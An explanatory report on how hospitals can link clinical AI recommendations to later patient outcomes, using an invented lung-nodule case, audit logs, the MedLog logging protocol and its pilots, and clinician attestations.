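# Linking clinical AI recommendations to later patient outcomes

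## From an AI recommendation to a patient's outcome

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to analyze scans, estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and suggest diagnoses or treatments. An AI recommendation is any output that the software's makers intend to inform a patient's care, such as an alert, a risk score, or a suggested diagnosis or treatment. A clinician, who may or may not read the output, decides what to do, and other people carry out the decision. Linking a recommendation to an outcome means finding out whether the patient's later health would have been different without it.

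Doctors faced the same problem with blood tests and X-rays long before AI. The review *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* notes that medical testing rarely improves health directly. A more accurate test helps only if it leads to a better diagnosis, the diagnosis leads to better treatment, and the treatment works. An older article, *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, calls this sequence the test-treatment pathway. A clinician who orders a blood test usually wants the answer, but AI software often runs on every scan or record whether or not anyone asked, so a clinician may not have read the result.

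### Five links and an invented patient

The causal chain from an AI recommendation to a patient's outcome has five links, and evidence can support or refute each one separately. In an invented example, a patient has a CT scan after a car accident. AI software flags a 7 mm nodule, a small round spot, in one lung and recommends a repeat scan in six months. Nobody does the repeat scan. Twenty months after the accident, doctors find lung cancer.

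| Link | What has to happen | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Output produced | The software generates a recommendation | The software flags the nodule and recommends a scan in six months |
| Output seen | The recommendation reaches a clinician | The radiologist may or may not open the AI result |
| Decision changed | The clinician decides something different from what he or she would have decided unaided | The radiologist, who had overlooked the nodule, asks for the repeat scan |
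| Care changed | The patient receives different care | Somebody books the scan and the patient attends; this did not happen |
| Health changed | The different care alters the course of the illness | An earlier scan catches the cancer while surgery can still cure it |

Apart from the software, the case is ordinary. Radiologists often find lung nodules on scans ordered for trauma or other unrelated reasons. *Adherence to guidelines for incidental pulmonary nodules* cites published figures of 10% to 59% for the share of patients who have one, and an earlier study in which 249 of 4,181 monitored patients (6%) turned out to have lung cancer. The recommended interval is also ordinary. Fuglsang, Andersen and colleagues (2025) report in *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark* that Danish hospitals follow guidelines recommending a scan at 6 to 12 months for nodules smaller than 8 mm. They traced 43,209 patients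 with a first nodule diagnosis through national registries and found that only 68.3% had any chest CT scan within a year.

*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the chain with separate symbols for the model's recommendation (R), whether it entered the clinician's decision (M), the treatment the clinician intended (D), the treatment the patient received (A) and the outcome (Y). The separation matters because hospital records usually contain A and Y but often lack M and D. Suppose the invented patient's record shows only the AI output and no second scan. The radiologist might never have opened the result, might have judged the nodule harmless, or might have requested a scan and had the request lost by the booking office. If the patient had been scanned at six months, as the AI recommended, the record would be no easier to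 interpret, because the radiologist might have requested the scan without the software.

Yang and colleagues also set a stricter standard for M than display. Exposure usually means that the software showed its recommendation to a clinician, rather than only computing it. A log entry proves that the software displayed the recommendation, but not that the clinician noticed it.

### People between the advice and the patient

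A radiologist, a referring doctor, a scheduler and the patient must each act before the flagged nodule gets a second scan, and researchers have observed failures at most of these steps.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the output of a nodule-detection tool with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. All 18 radiologists had full access to the AI results as they wrote their reports. The report and the software agreed completely on 104 scans (16.0%), and on 340 (52.3%) they disagreed about a nodule important enough to affect the patient's management. A senior thoracic radiologist, who could see the original reports, reviewed the disagreements and sided with the report in all but two. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues infer that many of the radiologists did not rely on the software. Their data don't show whether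 radiologists never looked at the output or looked at it and rejected it. If the reviewer was right, not following the software mostly served the patients well.

Even when clinicians certainly see AI advice, their decisions may not improve. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical care physicians decided how to support the circulation of patients in six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of sepsis experts rated the decisions. No form of AI advice made the decisions significantly better or worse than those of unaided physicians.

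Somebody then has to act on the recommendation. Repeat colonoscopies are a close parallel to the repeat scan, because a patient whose bowel was not clean enough for a proper examination should come back within a year. *Written Recommendation to Repeat Colonoscopy within 1 Year after Inadequate Bowel Preparation* describes a hospital where the endoscopy unit could not book the repeat itself, so the referring physician had to read the report and make a new request. When the report included a written recommendation, 61.4% of referring physicians made the request, compared with 35.5% when it did not. The recommendation helped, but even with it, more than a third of the patients who might have benefited were lost before anyone had asked them to attend.

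Patients can still miss follow-up after the request. *The FIND Program*, a study of a service that follows up on incidental imaging findings, lists among the reasons that staff could not reach the patient or physician, the patient or physician chose not to pursue the finding, the patient preferred another hospital system, or the patient had moved away. Some patients may also have had the follow-up scan at another institution, whose records the researchers could not see. It is also often unclear who is responsible for follow-up. For example, a trauma team that orders a scan to look for broken ribs does not normally run a lung clinic. Lee, Borah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis*, name unclear accountability for incidental findings as one reason why 50–60% of such patients in the United States do not get the follow-up that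 guidelines recommend.

### Time between the advice and the outcome

In the invented case, twenty months passed between the recommendation and the cancer diagnosis, and much else can happen to a patient in that time. Among the Danish nodule patients, 4.7% had been diagnosed with lung cancer by 24 months, while 12.0% had died of any cause. In *Age, comorbidity, life expectancy, and pulmonary nodule follow-up in older veterans*, 13.2% of 243 older American veterans died of lung cancer over four years of follow-up, and 23.0% died of something other than cancer. A count of deaths after a nodule alert will therefore include many that no scan could have prevented. A longer interval also gives patients more time to quit smoking, develop another illness or have another scan for an unrelated reason.

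Researchers therefore distinguish outcomes by their distance from the recommendation. A proximal outcome is an early result, such as an order for a test or the time to treatment. A distal outcome is a late result that matters to the patient, such as death, disability or advanced cancer. For the invented patient, a scan request in the first weeks would be a proximal outcome, and the stage of the cancer at diagnosis would be a distal one. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) treat proximal measures as generally easier to attribute to the AI, and distal ones, such as mortality, as weakly attributable unless the study design is strong.

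Lee and colleagues evaluated software that finds patients with lung nodules in radiology reports, scores their risk of cancer and tracks follow-up. Three American lung nodule clinics installed it. Between matched periods before and after installation, new patients rose from 138 to 232, and patients who had at least one invasive procedure rose from 61 to 100. Confirmed cancers rose from 37 to 48, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.32), and the median time to diagnosis went from 58 days to 57. The study had too few cancers to rule out a real gain, it had no concurrent comparison group, and the software's manufacturer took part in its design and analysis. The results are evidence of a change in which patients reached the clinics. Lee and colleagues did not measure survival, and even in studies that do, better decisions do not always lead to measurably better outcomes.

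### What would have happened otherwise

Claiming that a recommendation changed a patient's outcome means comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same patient without the recommendation. Nobody can observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, because the patient did receive one.

The counterfactual also needs to be specified carefully. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of a woman who takes two aspirins for a headache. Otherwise, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, and each alternative gives a different comparison. In the invented case, suppose the radiologist would have missed the nodule without the software. The patient would still have had no second scan, and doctors would have found the cancer at about the same time. On that comparison, the recommendation made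 no difference to the patient. A lawyer or a hospital safety committee will probably want to compare what happened with a world in which somebody did the scan at six months. That comparison is sensible, but it measures the harm from the missed scan rather than the effect of the AI, and discussions of such cases easily confuse the two.

No one can observe the same patient both with and without an AI recommendation, so researchers compare groups of patients. These comparisons are open to confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something other than the recommendation that also affects the outcome. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) give the standard example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two work equally well.

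Fuglsang and colleagues used Danish registries to follow 29,869 patients with lung nodules who were alive and free of lung cancer 13 months after diagnosis. Over the next 11 months, lung cancer developed in 1.4% of those who had already had a follow-up scan and 0.4% of those who had not. The difference probably arose because doctors scanned the patients whose nodules worried them and left alone those with tiny or plainly benign ones, which is how Fuglsang and colleagues interpret it. Continued scanning would also find some cancers sooner, which would widen the gap. The researchers could not adjust for nodule size or smoking because the registries recorded neither. Comparing patients flagged by an AI with those it did not flag can mislead in the same way. A risk score that works picks out the patients already in most danger, so a good alert would appear harmful.

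### The average effect and the single patient

The question of whether an AI "made a difference" can mean whether using it changes outcomes on average, across all the patients a hospital uses it for, or whether it caused one particular patient's outcome. Dawid and Musio call these the effects of causes and the causes of effects, and argue that they need different tools.

An AI recommendation's average effect comes entirely from patients who would have been treated differently without it. In *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan (2026) show this algebraically for any test result or AI output that informs treatment. The effect also depends on which patients those are, as an invented calculation by Yang and colleagues shows. It can be pictured as two hospitals using software that recommends treatment for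 everyone. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in half of the patients and does nothing for the other half. In the first hospital, clinicians follow the advice for 90% of the patients who benefit and 50% of those who don't. In the second, the figures are reversed. Both hospitals follow the advice 70% of the time, but the rate of bad outcomes is 4 percentage points lower in the first.

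Even a perfect estimate of a treatment's average effect doesn't settle whether the treatment caused a particular patient's recovery. Dawid and colleagues imagine a large, well-run trial in which 30% of people with headaches recover after aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Of every 100 people like her who take aspirin, 30 recover, and at most 12 of those would have recovered anyway, so aspirin caused at least 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%. It may have caused all 30, because the trial can't show whether any of them would have recovered without it. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range.

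Courts have had to treat the two questions separately. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. As Dawid and Musio recount, they had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had caused theirs. The court found that the general claim could be considered only at the highest dose, 80 mg, and that the specific claim was unproven in the two test cases. The invented nodule patient would face a similar problem. Even if a trial showed that nodule software reduces advanced cancer across a region, it would still be uncertain whether the patient's cancer grew from the nodule, or whether a scan at six months would have shown anything suspicious.

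### Who needs the answers, and why accuracy does not supply them

A hospital needs to know a system's average effect to decide whether to keep it, change its settings or switch it off, and needs to know its effect in a single case when reviewing a death. Manufacturers have money at stake. Kirchhoff and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes diagnostic software, consider payment by results plausible only where outcomes are attributable to the product and open to audit. Regulators have tended to focus on the device's performance. The US Food and Drug Administration's principles of good machine learning practice call for monitoring the performance of deployed models, but Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that this is insufficient without attention to how the AI affects patients' outcomes. Patients have an interest in both the average effect,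 usually before treatment, and the effect in their own case, usually after something has gone wrong.

Accuracy figures supply neither. The area under the curve (AUC), a common one, measures how reliably a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who won't. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, and reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the people it would help. They die sooner, and the model's predictions look as good as before or better. The paper also proves,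 in the simple setting it analyses, that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and so was useless for their decisions. For the single patient in the invented case, the software was accurate, since the nodule was there and six months was a reasonable interval.

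## Audit trails: recording what the AI said, who saw it and what followed

An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records showing that the software produced a recommendation, that a clinician saw it, and what happened next. Researchers need this evidence before they can study whether the recommendation changed a patient's health. Hospitals already keep part of the trail, because electronic health record (EHR) software adds a row to an audit log whenever a user opens or changes something in a patient's chart. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of an emergency physician who opens a scan of a patient's blood vessels at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log gains one row, which may hold the time, the physician's identity and role, the patient, the action, the item opened and the workstation. Judging whether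 the physician was on schedule or catching up after a delay requires interpreting that row alongside the ones around it.

### Why hospitals keep audit logs

Audit logs began as a privacy measure that lets a hospital find out who has looked at a patient's chart. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces them to the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Lawyers also use them. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes that in a malpractice case an audit trail can show whether a clinician opened an important note immediately or hours after a colleague wrote it. Researchers began using the logs later. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, for example, researchers used them to find out what physicians did after opening alerts in their EHR inboxes.

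Logs of who viewed or altered patient data mostly record clicks. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* describes the log of Epic, a large EHR vendor, as capturing every click that displays or modifies patient data. If AI software circles a nodule on an image that the radiologist already has open, the radiologist doesn't click anything, so the log may not record the event.

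### Checking the records against observers

Audit logs record the times of people's clicks fairly accurately. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers sat in on 101 clinic visits and noted when staff checked patients in and logged in and out of the EHR. On average, their times differed from the log's by about a minute or less.

The time between two clicks is much harder to interpret. A physician who opens a result and clicks again four minutes later may have spent the time reading it or talking to a nurse. Researchers usually assume that a user has stopped working after some period without a click, but the review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found that only 34 of 58 studies of active EHR time explained how they defined active time. Studies that relied on Epic's own measure used a five-second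 threshold. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* (2025) instead trained software to analyze recordings of clinicians' screens. On 86 minutes of real sessions, the software identified the task correctly for 94% of the time, but it measured active time less well when clinicians were writing notes than when they were reviewing results, because typing changes less on the screen. Even a perfect version would show only what was on the screen and whether it was changing.

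Staff type in many of the other times in a medical record, and these are less accurate. Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, put observers in the operating rooms of an American children's hospital and compared the observed times of 1,217 events, such as the first incision, with the times nurses entered. The nurses' times were wrong by more than a minute for 17% of events. The error rate was 1.3% when nurses charted an event immediately and 38% when they charted it more than 20 minutes late. Records can also overstate what staff did. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of gynecological operations with the electronic record. On video, surgical teams completed an average of 47% of safety checklist items, while the record showed 89%.

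Timestamps in an audit trail tend to vary in reliability. Software records early events automatically, such as producing its output, while people often enter later ones by hand, such as the start of a treatment. The measured time between an alert and a treatment may therefore partly reflect nurses' charting habits.

### MedLog, a proposed log for medical AI

Audit logs record what people do in the EHR, and they weren't built to record what AI models do. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for recording model use, called MedLog. It is modelled on syslog, the standard format in which computers and network devices report events to a central server. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields. The right-hand column below fills them in for the invented nodule patient.

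| Field | What it holds | For the nodule patient |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, timestamps, protocol version | A unique ID and the time the software ran |
| Model | Identifiers of the model and its version | The nodule software and its version number |
| User | The person or program that called the model | The imaging system, which sends every chest scan automatically |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output | The patient's hospital number |
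| Inputs | The data the model received, or a pointer to them | A pointer to the CT images |
| Artifacts (optional) | Intermediate products, such as confidence scores | The software's confidence that the spot is a nodule |
| Outputs | What the model produced for people to read | The flagged nodule and the advice to rescan in six months |
| Outcomes | Later actions or results, where available | Empty until somebody adds the missed scan or the cancer |
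| Feedback | Users' ratings or comments | The radiologist's verdict, if the software asks for one |

Software assembles the record from a series of messages. The first is sent when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then fails. Later messages add the output and, perhaps years afterwards, the outcome. The *MedLog API Specification*, published by the project's developers at Harvard's Zitnik Lab, gives every message an event ID. It also defines a run ID, shared by all messages from one use of the model, and a parent event ID, which points to an earlier message. The run ID and parent event ID are optional in version 0.0.1, so a hospital that wants to connect a cancer diagnosis to a nodule alert would have to require them.

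MedLog has no separate field for whether anyone read the output. The "user" is whoever or whatever called the model, which in the nodule case is a machine. The specification has a message for content shown to a human, but none for a human opening it. Noori and colleagues suggest that EHR audit-log traces of what clinicians do after viewing an AI output could go in the outcomes field. In one of their pilots, however, they stored clinicians' responses to alerts under feedback. Anyone comparing clinicians' exposure to AI output across hospitals would need to know where each hospital recorded it.

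### What the four pilots found

The largest clinical pilot was at the University Hospital of Bern, where an AI model called BEACON warns intensive care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing may be about to fail. It recalculates its risk scores every five minutes, and over 114 days it generated 223,840 records for 212 patient admissions. Clinicians had complained of alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour in the unit, at a similar rate whether or not the patient later deteriorated. The hospital now withholds alerts during that hour.

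The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside could have noticed. Among patients who had circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last blood test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, became more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors test the patients they worry about, so it gave low risk scores to patients who had not been tested recently. The developers had anticipated this problem, but their analysis before deployment excluded times when measurements were missing and found only a minor effect.

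In Ho Chi Minh City, a model monitored the pulse waveforms of 15 patients with tetanus for signs that the disease was getting worse. The pilot produced 3,406 records, 1,105 of them with a clinician's comments. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because the danger was already obvious. But the alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients, so they were not meant to affect care. The system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the log can show false alarms but has no entries for times when a patient got worse without an alert.

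The other two pilots were administrative. At the University of California San Diego, a language model helped complete a sepsis quality report. When asked the same question repeatedly, it gave matching answers 95.4% of the time, which measures consistency rather than accuracy. At Mount Sinai in New York, an Epic model predicted which patients would miss their appointments, generating 2.9 million records for 791,319 patients. It predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would miss their appointments, but 58.5% did, and it became less accurate in severe weather. One of the paper's many authors works for Epic. Linking the model's predictions to outcomes was easy because the outcome was known within a day of the last prediction and was recorded in the same scheduling system.

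The pilots are good evidence that logging finds faults in models, but much weaker evidence that it can connect a recommendation to a patient's health. Bern was the only pilot in which the output reached clinicians who were treating the patient, and its analysis stopped at the next blood test.

### What an evaluator would add

Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that auditing an AI system's effect on outcomes requires an evaluator to have at least eight classes of telemetry, meaning data that systems collect automatically as they run.

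Two of the classes cover cases where the model did not run. Eligibility data list the patients for whom the software should have produced an output, and availability data show whether it was working at the time. MedLog starts a record when a person or system calls a model. If the nodule software was down on the night of the accident, the patient would have no MedLog record, and a researcher working only from MedLog would not know about the patient.

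Exposure data cover what appeared on the screen, when, where and to whom. Action data cover the response, such as an acknowledgment, an override or an order. Kirchhoff and colleagues also want an outcome window, which fixes in advance how long afterwards an event still counts, and a set of confounders, such as how ill the patient was and how many staff were on duty. MedLog's inputs might include the severity of the patient's illness but would rarely include staffing levels.

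The last two classes are a governance trail, which holds the linkage keys, version numbers and reasons for overrides, and a set of extra fields for language models. The language-model fields include the documents the model retrieved, its response time and its computing cost. Kirchhoff and colleagues don't recommend saving every prompt in full, because prompts can contain sensitive clinical and legal material. They suggest that each hospital set its own policy, which might be to keep scrambled identifiers or redacted samples.

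The scheme is a proposal, and no hospital has tested it as a whole. Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a framework emphasizing AI's contribution could look like support for vendors' arguments for payment, since two of them work for a software maker. That worry seems to apply least to the telemetry list, because the same data would also show if a product had no effect.

### Following the nodule through the records

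Suppose the hypothetical patient's hospital uses MedLog, and ordinary systems for everything else. A researcher would have to join records from at least six places to connect the AI's recommendation to the cancer diagnosis twenty months later.

| Event | Where the record is | What joins it to earlier events | How the join can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the nodule | MedLog | Patient number and scan number | The software vendor stores only its own case number |
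| Radiologist sees the result | Audit log of the EHR or image viewer | Patient number, user and time | The mark appears automatically, so nobody clicks |
| Radiologist signs the report | Radiology reporting system | Scan number | The advice is a sentence of free text that no search picks up |
| Somebody requests a second scan | Ordering system | Patient number and type of scan | The request has no reference to the first scan |
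| Patient has the second scan | Booking and imaging systems | Order number | The patient goes to another hospital |
| Doctors diagnose cancer | Pathology system or cancer registry | Name and date of birth, or a national number | The other hospital uses a different patient number |

The MedLog run ID exists only in the first row. Unless someone has modified the ordering system to carry the ID, nothing in the request for a second scan links it to an AI. The researcher has to infer the connection from the patient, the type of scan and the date. A chest CT seven months later for suspected pneumonia would also match, even if it had nothing to do with the AI's output.

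In the invented case the trail stops earlier, because nobody did the second scan. Audit logs have no entry for a scan that never took place, so the researcher has to set a date after which it counts as missed, and then check whether the patient had one elsewhere. If there is a request but no scan, the failure was probably in booking or attendance. If there is no request either, the researcher has to check the report to see whether the radiologist mentioned the nodule, and then the audit log to see whether the radiologist opened the AI result.

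An audit trail can easily fail to record whether a doctor read a recommendation. *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care* describes a randomized trial in which the software logged each new message it generated for a doctor. The doctors could see that a message was waiting but had to click to read it, and the researchers did not log those clicks. The trial found that the system did not improve the quality of care, but the researchers couldn't distinguish doctors who never opened a message from those who read one and did nothing more about it.

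### Where the trail breaks

Some AI advice never enters the hospital's systems. Noori and colleagues point out that MedLog would not capture a clinician's use of a consumer chatbot on a personal phone. Keeping a proper record of such use by hand takes more work than a busy doctor will do. For *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, which compared ChatGPT with intensive care specialists, the researchers saved every chat as a PDF, copied each answer into a separate document with the date and model, and took a screenshot of the model name and the computer's clock at the start of each session. Chatbot use also contaminates comparisons, because doctors treating patients in a group "without AI" may have consulted a chatbot.

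The version of the model also matters. If the vendor updated the nodule software in the months after the accident and the hospital kept no version number, nobody could rerun the version that analyzed the patient's scan. An unchanged model can also behave differently when its inputs change. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit, an Israeli health service, switched to a new kit for one blood test in March 2023. Its monitoring system detected the shift in the results. A simulation suggested that after 18 months the change would have moved the predicted risk of hospitalization by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients. The effect was small because the model gave little weight to that test.

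Clocks that disagree can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the nodule software finishes at 10:00, but its server clock runs four minutes fast and stamps the output 10:04. The radiologist reads the output and signs the report at 10:02 by the hospital's clock. The joined record then shows the report before the AI's advice, and a researcher would conclude that the advice could not have influenced it. Errors of this size hardly matter when tracking a scan due in six months, but they matter when checking whether the radiologist saw the output before signing.

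Storage is another problem for late outcomes. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could generate gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day, and suggest that hospitals might keep summaries longer than detailed records. By the time doctors found the invented patient's cancer, the detailed record of the nodule alert might be gone. Noori and colleagues also suggest saving full detail only for risky cases, but acknowledge that this would fill the log with cases that people already thought unusual. The nodule alert would have looked routine, so its full detail might never have been saved.

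Patients may also leave the health system, and many outcomes appear months or years later in another system, a registry or an insurer's claims database. The hospital that did the scan may never learn of a death at home. National registries solve much of this problem, but, like the Danish ones, they may lack details such as nodule size that a hospital's own records would normally contain. Researchers therefore often have to choose between complete follow-up and detailed clinical data.

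Common standards would make the records easier to join. Noori and colleagues propose using FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health data, to tie each MedLog record to a standard entry for the patient, the clinician and the audit event. To mark what came from an AI, they use PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. PROV distinguishes between things, the activities that produced them, and the people or software responsible. The nodule software would appear as a software agent, the radiologist as a person, and the flagged nodule as the product of a particular run. The mark would have to be kept when results are copied. If the radiologist types the software's measurement into the report, it will appear there as the radiologist's own. Noori and colleagues say that MedLog still needs a community consensus on how different systems should exchange its records.

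Clinicians may also change their behavior if they know someone is reading the log. Eberhard and colleagues want hospitals to treat assessing or disciplining individuals as a high-risk use of audit logs that requires separate justification and oversight. If a hospital judged radiologists on how often they opened AI results, they would probably open more, and a click would become weaker evidence that anyone had read the result.

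### Why a complete log does not show cause

The Bern pilot shows that even when the logging works, it can remain uncertain whether an alarm caused what followed. The researchers compared the four hours after a BEACON circulation alarm with the four hours after randomly chosen moments without an alarm in the same patients' stays. A lactate test followed 74% of the alarms and 60% of the other moments. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the next test came at 1.84 times the rate after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). The order of events is clear, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

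BEACON raises an alarm when a patient seems to be deteriorating, and a good intensive care doctor orders a lactate test for the same reason. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern would look the same if the doctors had never seen the alarms. Comparing moments from the same patients removes differences between patients, but not the difference between a patient's bad hours and good ones. More detailed logging wouldn't fix this, because the comparison needs similar patients, in similar condition, whose doctors received no alarm. The pilot took place inside a randomized trial of BEACON, so such patients may exist, but all 212 admissions in the pilot came from the group whose doctors got the alarms.

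Kirchhoff and colleagues likewise say of their own list that telemetry makes exposure and response visible, but a study design has to establish the cause. A log can still rule out a cause. If the radiologist signed the report without ever opening the AI result, and the result appeared nowhere else, it did not influence the report.

A log can also give better evidence that advice changed a decision if it records what the clinician planned to do before the advice arrived. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about errors in blood thinner prescriptions. When an alert led a clinician to change a prescription, the EHR kept the new order and discarded the original. That made sense for a pharmacy, which needs only the final order, but it meant the researchers could not document the errors their alerts had caught.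 They went to the hospital's IT staff to address the gap.

Radiology rarely has an equivalent of the original order, so even a complete log with matching clocks may not show whether the AI influenced the radiologist. In the invented patient's case, the software flags the nodule at 10:00, and the radiologist opens the result at 10:03 and signs a report recommending a second scan at 10:07. The radiologist may have overlooked the nodule until 10:03, or may have spotted it at 9:58 and opened the AI result as a formality. A draft saved before 10:03 would help to settle this, but without one, only the radiologist might know.

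## Clinician attestations, and whether the AI really changed the decision

When the logs can't show whether the AI influenced a radiologist's decision, the hospital can ask the radiologist for an attestation, which is a clinician's own statement of whether and how the AI influenced a decision. Attestations are easy to collect, and they come from the person who made the decision. But radiologists have to say what they would have done without the software, and they may not know.

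### Four kinds of attestation

Hospitals and researchers mostly collect attestations in four ways. The examples continue the invented case of the lung nodule.

| Form | In the nodule case | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming or dismissing an alert | The radiologist clicks "agree" beside the flagged nodule | A clinician saw the output and judged it at a known time | Whether the radiologist had already spotted the nodule |
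| Coded override reason | The radiologist rejects the flag and picks "benign appearance" from a menu | The advice arrived and the clinician rejected it | Whether the reason is the true one or the quickest to click |
| Statement in the note | The report contains the sentence "AI-detected nodule, reviewed" | The clinician used the output in writing the report | Whether the report would have mentioned the nodule anyway |
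| Later survey | A month later, the radiologist rates how helpful the software is | Clinicians' general opinion of the software | What happened in any one decision |

A click on an alert is better evidence of exposure than a display log, because it shows that somebody responded. In the study of TREWS, an AI warning system for sepsis, clinicians could confirm or dismiss alerts. But confirming an alert doesn't show that it changed the decision, because a radiologist who had already spotted a nodule would click "agree" just as readily as one who had missed it. Dismissals are easier to interpret. If the radiologist rejected the flag and left the nodule out of the report, a later repeat scan probably had another cause.

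Another weakness of statements in notes is that reporting software can insert them automatically. If every report from a department contains the same line about AI review, the line shows only which template the department uses.

### How mistaken attestations bias an estimate

Clinicians forget AI advice that changed their minds, and they also credit the AI with things they would have done anyway. Whether these errors cancel out depends on how often the AI really changes decisions.

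When software rarely changes clinicians' decisions, even a modest rate of wrongly crediting it can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations and changes the decision in 100 cases. Clinicians remember and report 70 of the 100, but they also credit the software in 20% of the 900 cases where it made no difference, which adds 180. The hospital counts 250 changed decisions, and only 28% of them are real. If the software instead changes 600 decisions and clinicians make errors at the same rates, they report 420 of the 600 and wrongly add 80 of the other 400. The hospital then counts 500, which is 100 too few.

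The errors do more damage if they depend on how the patient fared. Suppose software with no effect on outcomes is used for 1,000 patients, of whom 800 do well. When asked afterwards, clinicians credit the software in 30% of the cases that went well and 10% of those that went badly. The credited group then has 240 patients who did well and 20 who did not, a success rate of 92%, while the rate among the other 740 patients is 76%. A researcher comparing the groups would find a large benefit that was only a product of hindsight. Collecting the attestation before anyone knows the outcome prevents this.

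Legal risk gives clinicians reasons to record more or less than they remember. A radiologist who dismissed a flag on what turned out to be cancer may prefer a record with no mention of the flag. One who followed bad advice may want the record to show that the software suggested it. Others may write "independently reviewed" in every report as a precaution. Staff also tend to record what the hospital expects of them, as the surgical teams did with their safety checklists.

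### Writing the plan twice

Researchers can avoid asking clinicians what they would have done without the AI by recording each decision twice. The clinician writes a plan, which the system saves before showing the AI's advice, and then writes the plan again. Every patient then has a saved first draft, which the radiologist's case lacked. The difference between the two plans measures the AI's influence without relying on the clinician's memory or explanation.

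*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Twenty-one community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a note with a diagnosis and any tests or prescriptions, and sent it to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text. The researchers had instructed the LLM to respond as a supervising physician, with a few short, practical points. The worker then revised the note or left it unchanged.

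A physician at the clinic examined every patient independently, without the LLM, wrote a separate plan and provided all the care. The physician later rated both of the health worker's notes without being told which one the worker had written after getting the LLM's advice.

The advice plainly influenced the workers, who changed the tests in 33% of notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they attested that the LLM had helped them provide better care.

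The physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the plans that workers had written unaided. With the advice, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, a difference well within chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medication fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41.1%, but the number of tests that physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Physicians judged the two plans equally harmful in 51% of cases. When they preferred one, they chose the unaided plan almost as often as the revised one. There was weak evidence that the advice prevented about one very harmful plan per 100 patients.

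A software error meant that physicians always saw the unaided note first until February 25, so the researchers used these ratings only from the 491 later visits, and their main tables cover 450 of those. The order mattered because physicians judged whichever note they saw first more harshly. The blinding was also imperfect. Physicians who guessed which note followed the advice were right 58% of the time, and they rated a note more highly if they believed the LLM had contributed to it. That bias would have slightly favored the LLM, but adjusting for the guesses barely changed the results.

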